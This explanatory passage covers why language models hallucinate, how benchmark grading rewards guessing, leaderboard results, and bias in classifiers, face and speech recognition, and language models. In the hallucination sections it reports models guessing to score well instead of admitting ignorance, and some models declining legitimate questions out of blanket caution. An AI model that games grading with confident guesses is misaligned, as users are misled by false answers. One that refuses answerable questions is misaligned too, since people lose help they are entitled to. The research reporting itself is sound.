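Such an answer need not be a lie. Lying means stating something one takes to be false, and a model that invents a title may have no information about the real one. Outdated knowledge is different again, because a model that names last year's champion is repeating something that used to be true. In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but processes it badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. (They do count this as a hallucination,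 of a kind that contradicts the prompt, so the boundary is not settled.)

Automatic marking counts some correct answers as errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer may fail to match the answer key only because the key omits a valid alternative.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them.

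A set of plausible statements contains $V$ valid statements and $E$ errors. A test draws half its statements from the training text and half at random from the errors. We can apply this test to any language model by counting a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/E$.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. It generates each of these with probability above $1/E$, so they make up at least 10% of its output.

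Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold make up about 10% of its own output too. Valid statements can fill only a little of that space, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/E$. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in judging}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta.$$

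The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test has half the weight in the judging error rate. For birthdays, $V/E$ is about 1/364. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that are above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. In the example, the model misjudges 10% of the test, so if $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17.7% of what it writes is false.

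### Facts that appear only once

The lowest error rate a model can reach in judging statements depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, and language models rarely misspell words. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model can give it reliably only if it was in its training data.

In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

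The model could memorise all 20 million one-off birthdays and still know nothing about these other people. If it imitates its source, it will state their birthdays as often as the source does, but it will have to guess, and its guesses will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, one without post-training, to get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong.

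The exact theorem allows for bad luck in the sample. With a singleton rate $s$ (20% here) and $N$ training statements, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

$$s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

For 100 million statements and a perfectly calibrated model, this is 18%. For one million it is under 8%, and for a thousand the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that facts are completely random and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Neither assumption is quite true. But the theory agrees with the common observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but often invent one for an obscure academic.

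### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some theorems conclude that every language model must hallucinate. In one sense this is trivial. As Kalai and Vempala observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one. Their theorem is about the rate, and it has three main premises:

- The model is calibrated.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
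- No unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.

Under these premises, the hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact absent from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker version of the third premise, in which the chance that an unseen statement is true may differ from the average by a limited factor. It also notes that one form of the bound gives no useful limit when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

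*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples and can produce the full range of valid text will also produce invalid text. Avoiding errors therefore means giving up some of that range.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues used computability theory to argue that every model must answer some question wrongly. They listed all possible models and all possible questions, then defined the "truth" so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. The argument requires that the truth can be any computable function and that any output other than the right answer, including "I don't know", counts as a hallucination.

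Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program could answer what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. It escapes all of these theorems because it isn't calibrated to ordinary text, produces only a narrow range of answers, and is allowed to decline questions.

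The reply is correct, but the database is a poor substitute for a chatbot. A program that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates either. The practical problem is how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. This problem is especially hard in long answers. In a biography with 30 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false.

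### Can a language model tell when it doesn't know?

Language models contain some information about their own reliability. OpenAI's 2023 measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Another way to detect invented facts is to ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures such disagreement by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. The result is 0 if ten answers all agree and about 1.03 if they split into groups of 5, 3 and 2. This detects arbitrary guesses, but a model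 that repeats a common misconception every time will also score 0.

Whether a model invents an answer can depend on how the question is worded. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about terms and entities that don't exist. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. So they could often reject a concept when asked about it directly, yet defined it when the question assumed it existed. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined more of the invented concepts also tended to decline more of the real ones, so some of the low rates reflect general caution.

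A model can hallucinate much less often just by declining to answer more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and declined the other 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and declined only 2.5%. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness.

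### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer more often, but on the usual tests a model scores higher on average by guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

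They propose penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. At 90% confidence it can expect to gain 0.6 points, and at 60% to lose 0.6. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state them in the instructions, because a model can't choose the best threshold without knowing the penalty.

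OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row below applies the 3-point penalty to the article's figures.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −201 | −56 |

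The older model scores higher under ordinary grading, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With the penalty, the newer model scores much higher than the older one, but a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. When the newer model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time.

Kalai and colleagues base their argument on incentives and don't report testing whether a model trained under different grading hallucinates less. OpenAI also released a model that guessed less and, by the company's figures, scored slightly lower on accuracy, so the incentive is not overwhelming. Grading probably contributes to hallucination, but we don't know how much.

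### Do newer models make fewer errors?

The most useful recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which counts wrong answers separately from refusals. It uses 6,000 difficult questions that a program generated from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, and are told that declining is better than being wrong.

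The test's main score, or index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread because a model can lower it by declining to answer. The lowest rate on the leaderboard in early September 2026 was 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters, which must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

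Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, keeps updating the results. The missing columns in the table were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88 |
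| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |

Out of every 100 questions, Google's newer Gemini model got only one more right than the older model but 19 fewer wrong, so the two differ almost entirely in how they handle questions they can't answer. The older model's figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the newer model's come from Artificial Analysis in March and April 2026.

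OpenAI's models improved in a different way. Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5 in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Right answers rose by 18 points between the two models, and wrong ones fell by 12. The newer model could answer more questions correctly, but it still guessed at most of the ones it couldn't.

Anthropic's models have become more willing to guess. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose from 36% to 67% and wrong ones fell from 31% to 24%, but the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 73%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* noted the same pattern in one step, with a hallucination rate 14 points above that of Opus 4.8 and an index 7 points higher. (It put the Opus 5 rate at 50%, while the August scores from Artificial Analysis imply 62%.)

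Part of the rise may be due to a change in which questions the rate covers. It covers only those the model still gets wrong, and as the model learns more, these may increasingly be questions with a tempting wrong answer.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44, on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in early September. Its accuracy was outside the top three, which puts it at about 65% at most. With an index of 44, that means the model got no more than about 21% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so later scores may not be comparable.

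Newer models therefore make fewer errors on these questions, mostly because they know more. The best of them still answer more than a fifth of the questions wrongly, despite being told to decline when unsure. When Fable 5.1 answered instead of declining, it was wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5. These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the leading models of 2025. As with Swag and ImageNet-A, that selection may also exaggerate the progress of later models.

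### Search and reasoning

Search lets a model read an answer instead of recalling it, which nearly removes the problem on short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of SimpleQA, reports near-perfect performance when models can use tools, so it recommends the test only for measuring what models know without tools.

Search helps less when no page contains the answer, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess after a failed search. Models also have to recognise when they need to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but good judgement may suit this task. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it usually declined to answer when it didn't know. A program could send the declined questions to a search engine.

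Reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted one D, where DeepSeek-V3 had failed. Reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birthday, although it might give a model the chance to notice that it is guessing. OpenAI states, without giving figures, that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for the models at the top of the September leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra's index was 44 with high reasoning effort and 43 with a higher setting, and Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 67% between its two highest settings.

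## Bias in classifiers: definitions and measured gaps between groups

Researchers test a system on each group separately and compare the results, because a lower average error rate doesn't show which groups benefit. They disagree about which results should match.

### Three criteria of fairness

Suppose a program scores each person's risk of having a disease or of being arrested again, and labels everyone above a threshold "high-risk". Let $Y=1$ for people who really have the disease or are later arrested, and $Y=0$ for everyone else. Most of the debate about bias is over three criteria.

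| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | A useless program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of people rated high risk | A coin flip |
| Equal error rates | The share of $Y=0$ people rated high risk (the false positive rate) and the share of $Y=1$ people rated low risk (the miss rate) | A coin flip |
| Equal meaning of a score | Among people with the same score, the share with $Y=1$ | One that gives everybody the average risk of their group |

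As the last column shows, a program can meet any of these criteria without being accurate. Accuracy does not guarantee fairness by every criterion either. If 50% of one group and 20% of another have a disease, a program that makes no errors will have unequal selection rates, because it will rate 50% of the first group and 20% of the second as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

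Scores can have the same meaning in two groups and still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each group are ill. In the first group, the program gives 300 people a score of 90%, and 270 of them are ill. The second group is harder to diagnose, so the program gives its 300 highest-scoring people only 60%, and 180 of them are ill. Every score is accurate, but a clinic that treats people with scores above 80% will treat nobody from the second group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how groups that are harder to predict get less extreme scores and are likely to be under-represented among the people selected.

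### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova showed that both claims were correct and that one largely followed from the other.

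Her argument needs only some counting. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, the share with $Y=1$. If the program's miss rate is $m$, it correctly rates $p(1-m)N$ people as high risk. Its precision $v$ is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, so for every $v$ correct ratings there are $1-v$ wrong ones. The number of false positives is therefore $p(1-m)N\times(1-v)/v$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who could have been false positives gives

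$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, a group with a base rate of 0.5 has a false positive rate of 0.20, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 has a false positive rate of 0.05.

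| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with $Y=1$ | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (%) | 80 | 80 |
| Miss rate (%) | 20 | 20 |
| False positive rate (%) | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy (%) | 80 | 92 |

Removing the gap in false positive rates creates another gap. To lower group A's rate to 5% at the same precision, the program would have to miss 80% of the people in group A with $Y=1$, instead of 20%. If the false positive and miss rates were both 20% in each group, a high-risk rating would be right 80% of the time in group A but 50% in group B.

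Chouldechova also calculates how unequal false positive rates affect sentences. Suppose a judge gives three years to defendants rated high-risk and one year to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A would serve 0.3 years longer on average than those in group B, which is the two-year difference in sentence multiplied by the 15-point difference in false positive rates.

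Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They ask for three things: a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance in each group, people with $Y=1$ should have the same average score $a$ in both groups, and people with $Y=0$ should have the same average score $b$ in both groups. If scores are calibrated in this way, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

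$$p=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

Since $a$ and $b$ are the same for both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where $a=1$ and $b=0$ and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

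### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem doesn't show that a gap of any particular size is unavoidable. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica reported a ratio closer to 2, so base rates explain much of the disparity but not all of it. Part of the rest arises because COMPAS also missed black reoffenders less often than white ones.

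More accurate prediction also reduces the gap. If precision rises to 98% and the miss rate falls to 2%, the false positive rates in the example become 2% and 0.5%. The difference falls from 15 points to 1.5, but group A's rate is still four times group B's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the gap has shrunk because one subtracts the rates and the other divides them.

The base rate itself may be wrong, because courts usually record arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch 90% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 24%. By the theorem, the criteria would conflict for predicting arrests, although they need not conflict for predicting crimes.

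Many important gaps have little to do with the theorem. A program that checks whether two photographs show the same person can, in principle, have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate for every group, whatever share of the comparisons are genuine matches, so the theorem does not justify group differences in those rates.

### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps come from sampling. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on different mixtures of male and female patients and found that the classifiers did worse on whichever sex was under-represented. Adding examples from the under-represented group is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't help if the labels are wrong. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, a network trained on their diagnoses will miss it more often in women too. Testing the network against those same diagnoses won't reveal the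 problem.

The label can also be a poor proxy for what the developer wants to know. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave black patients unfairly low scores, and would have done so even if its cost predictions had been perfect. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

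Removing race or sex from the inputs rarely solves the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. Gichoya and colleagues found in 2022 that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. The program in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof is also not given the group a person belongs to.

The training objective can create a gap between groups even when the data and labels are good. Suppose a change to a network lowers the error rate by one percentage point for a group that makes up 90% of the data and raises it by eight points for the other 10%. The average error rate falls by 0.1 points, so ordinary training favours the change. Group-robust training, which raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs, would not make this change if the smaller group already had the higher loss.

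### Guessing gender from a face

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin type, because an average for all women or all darker-skinned people could have hidden the worst results.

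All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the same programs and added two from companies the original study had not named.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2018 study (% wrong) | Darker-skinned women, 2019 study (% wrong) | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 study (% wrong) | Lighter-skinned men, 2019 study (% wrong) |
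|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 | – | 0.0 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | – | 0.0 |

In little more than a year, the gap between these two groups fell by about 19 percentage points at Microsoft, 30 at Face++ and 18 at IBM, with no loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM said they had retrained their programs on more varied data. The two companies that had not faced public criticism still had large gaps, which suggests that the problem was fixable but that companies had not been looking for it.

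The improvement may look larger than it was, because Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs as the original study. The companies knew about that test and had a strong incentive to do well on it, so new photographs would have been a better check.

### Recognising a face

Face recognition, unlike guessing someone's gender, involves judging whether two photographs show the same person. A program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but produces more false negatives.

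*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured the false positive and false negative rates of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False positive rates were generally highest for people of West African, East African and East Asian descent. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a cause.

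Face recognition has since become much more accurate, but the gap in false positives has not disappeared. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Grother reports that one algorithm, using the same threshold for everybody, confused two West African men aged 20 to 35 about 15 times as often as two eastern European men in the same age group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the same algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

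Even tiny error rates matter when a program searches a large collection of photographs. NIST gives the example of an algorithm that confuses one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. If it searches a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men for a woman who isn't there, it has about an 18% chance of returning a false match. For a man who isn't there, the chance is 0.8%, although the gallery contains four times as many men.

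NIST also measures searches directly, using a gallery of about 350,000 people from eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth. One algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for eastern European women. Part of this difference arises because the gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women. If the algorithm compares the new photograph with each gallery photograph separately, adjusting for this imbalance reduces the factor to about 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

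The gap has shrunk greatly for some algorithms. NIST reports that some developers have addressed it since 2019, but that leading algorithms generally still have uneven error rates across groups. It attributes the differences in false positives to training data that lacks diversity, and to developers who don't train for equal rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photographs, such as those that under-expose dark skin or come from a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people, increase missed matches. Better cameras can help with that, but false positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

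NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This protects that group, but it makes the program miss more genuine matches in every group, which disadvantages the people who need those matches.

### British police tests

The UK's National Physical Laboratory tests face recognition at the settings police use, and in 2023 it tested an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC for two police forces. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that some settings for live recognition produced no significant demographic differences. At lower thresholds, however, false positives increased and disproportionately affected black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

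Results were much worse for the software behind the Police National Database, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested next. Police use this software, from the company Cognitec, to compare a suspect's image with more than 19 million custody photographs. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the false positive rates at a lower setting:

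| People searched for | Searches that returned a false match (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04 |
| Asian | 4.0 |
| Black | 5.5 |
| Black men | 0.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 |

The false match rate for black people was more than 100 times that for white people, and most false matches among black people involved women. As in *Gender Shades*, reporting results by race alone would have hidden the worst-affected group. False matches can lead to wrongful arrest.

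The police database was also running version 5.5 of the program when version 5.9 was already available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The laboratory had tested only the older version, so its results may not apply to newer ones.

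The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that some settings of the new algorithm give high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. In 2026 the laboratory also tested a live-recognition algorithm from Corsight, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant demographic differences at two thresholds.

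This result is encouraging, but a study can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Suppose the true false positive rate is 0.01% for one group and 0.1% for another, and a laboratory runs 1,000 searches for each. It should expect about 0.1 false matches in the first group and one in the second, far too few to detect the tenfold gap. A strict threshold makes errors rarer, which is good for the people involved, but it also makes any remaining gap harder to measure.

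A strict threshold also protects people only if the police use it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The choice of setting has therefore mattered as much as the algorithm for the Police National Database.

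### Recognising speech

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says ten words and the program gets one wrong, leaves out another and inserts an extra one, the rate is 30%.

Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They used interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. All five systems did worse on black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35%, compared with 19% for white speakers.

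Differences in vocabulary or grammar could have explained the gap, so Koenecke and colleagues also compared identical short phrases spoken by black and white speakers. The gap was just as large. They concluded that the speech recognition systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because their training data contained too little speech from black Americans.

Error rates have fallen a lot since then. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, reported a word error rate of 16.2% on the collection of African American speech from which Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of black speakers. An earlier model, trained mostly on audiobooks, had a rate of 35.6%. Whisper's training had no fairness constraint, so the improvement came from more varied data and a better model.

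A newer system makes fewer than half as many errors on the speech of black Americans, but we can't tell from these figures whether the racial gap has closed, because the test had no matched group of white speakers. If error rates had halved for everyone, the gap measured in 2020 would have fallen from 16 points to 8, but the error rate for black speakers would still be nearly twice that for white speakers. Repeating the original comparison on current systems would show whether the gap has closed.

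Newer systems can also treat people unequally by inventing text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. These inventions would barely change an average word error rate, but they could easily mislead a doctor reading the transcript.

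### Fairness at a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital for four diagnostic tasks, including detecting collapsed lungs. They compared error rates by age, sex, race, and race and sex together. Ordinary training left gaps between groups, and the gaps tended to be larger in networks that encoded more information about a patient's group.

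They then tried several corrections. Some gave more weight to groups that were small or on which the network did badly, as in group-robust training. Others trained the network to discard information about the patient's group, by penalising the network whenever a second one could recover that information. These methods reduced the gaps on new X-rays from the same hospital, often with little loss of overall accuracy.

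The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. A network's accuracy at the original hospital predicted its accuracy elsewhere well, but its fairness there did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For some combinations of disease and patient group, the fairest networks at the original hospital were also fair elsewhere, while for others there was no relationship or the opposite one.

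Corrections tested on the bird photographs had a similar weakness. A gap between error rates depends on the patients, the scanners and how doctors assign labels, all of which differ between hospitals. Choosing the network with the smallest gap at one hospital therefore partly means choosing the one that best suits that hospital's patients, scanners and labelling. Yang and colleagues got better results at new hospitals by choosing the networks that encoded the least information about which groups patients belonged to.

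Fairness corrections can also worsen results at the original hospital. Haoran Zhang and colleagues found in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) that methods which equalised results between groups did so by making them worse for every group. The impossibility theorem also applies, because many diseases are more common in older patients. If a network has equal error rates for young and old patients, the same score will generally correspond to a different probability of disease in each group.

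Later work suggests that larger, more general models still have this problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested models that learn from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports instead of a fixed set of labels. Across five collections from different countries, the models missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially black women. Board-certified radiologists who read the same kind of images showed smaller disparities, so the difficulty of the X-rays is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

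## Bias in language models

Researchers can look for bias in a chest X-ray classifier by comparing its error rates across groups, because each X-ray has a correct reading. Much of what a language model writes has no correct version. For example, a bear in a children's story can be male or female, so one story can't show that a model is biased, and researchers have to collect many answers to see a pattern.

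Researchers test language models for several kinds of bias. Stereotyped output is text that portrays groups in a distorted way. An unequal decision is one that would change if the person belonged to another group. Implicit bias appears in indirect tests or decisions even though the model's answers to direct questions reject the stereotype. A model can pass a test for one kind of bias and fail a test for another.

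### Counting characters in stories

Researchers usually measure stereotyped output by giving a model the same open-ended request many times, counting how often each group appears, and comparing the counts with some reference. The University of Washington's *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a test in which six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, completed stories about a talking animal on its way to a farm, kitchen, river or store. Across 23,800 responses, 41% of the characters were male, 2% were female, and the rest were neutral or had no gender.

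Male characters are a minority of all the characters but about 95% of those with a gender, so how biased the results look depends on which group is used for comparison. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers use neutral characters to avoid gender bias. If so, they reduced the number of male characters but left almost no female ones. Many tests would miss a side effect like this because they check only associations that researchers chose beforehand, as Pan, Raj and Zhu point out in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*.

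### Choosing between two people

Researchers test for unequal decisions by describing the same people again with only their group changed. Suppose a model must promote either P or Q, and P is better qualified. The researchers vary which candidate has a woman's name and which is listed first. The table shows whom three hypothetical models would choose.

| Version of the prompt | Goes by qualifications | Always prefers the woman | Always prefers the first candidate |
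|---|---|---|---|
| P (woman), then Q (man) | P | P | P |
| P (man), then Q (woman) | P | Q | P |
| Q (man), then P (woman) | P | P | Q |
| Q (woman), then P (man) | P | Q | Q |

All three models give the same answer to the first version, so only the swaps can tell them apart.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two candidates and then swapped the labels. When being chosen helped the candidate, as with a promotion or a loan, most models chose women slightly more often than men. When it hurt the candidate, as with a layoff or an eviction, the choices were close to even. Ethnicity had almost no effect. In the favourable cases, most models showed no statistically significant difference, and the difference across all models was extremely small.

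Candidate order had a marked effect. In the favourable cases, most models tended to prefer the candidate listed first. This is an example of models' general sensitivity to prompts, but it can also produce unequal treatment. Suppose a model chooses the first of two equal candidates 60% of the time, and a company's software lists the man first in 70% of mixed pairs. The model then chooses the man in 54% of those pairs, although it does not use gender.

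Other studies found larger effects of group membership, sometimes in the opposite direction. The University of Washington reports that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. They never favoured names associated with black men over those associated with white men. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) found that pronouns and country influenced which software tasks models assigned to people, even after accounting for other differences between their profiles.

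The results may conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of model. The résumé study used embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. Rozado tested models that write an answer, and developers had given them post-training that discourages discrimination. The candidates, jobs and wording also differed between studies, so none of these results is a fixed property of language models.

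### Associations that direct questions miss

Psychologists have long known that people who reject a stereotype can still associate a group with it. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words using two keys. People who have learned to connect men with careers tend to respond faster when men's names share a key with career words than when they share one with family words.

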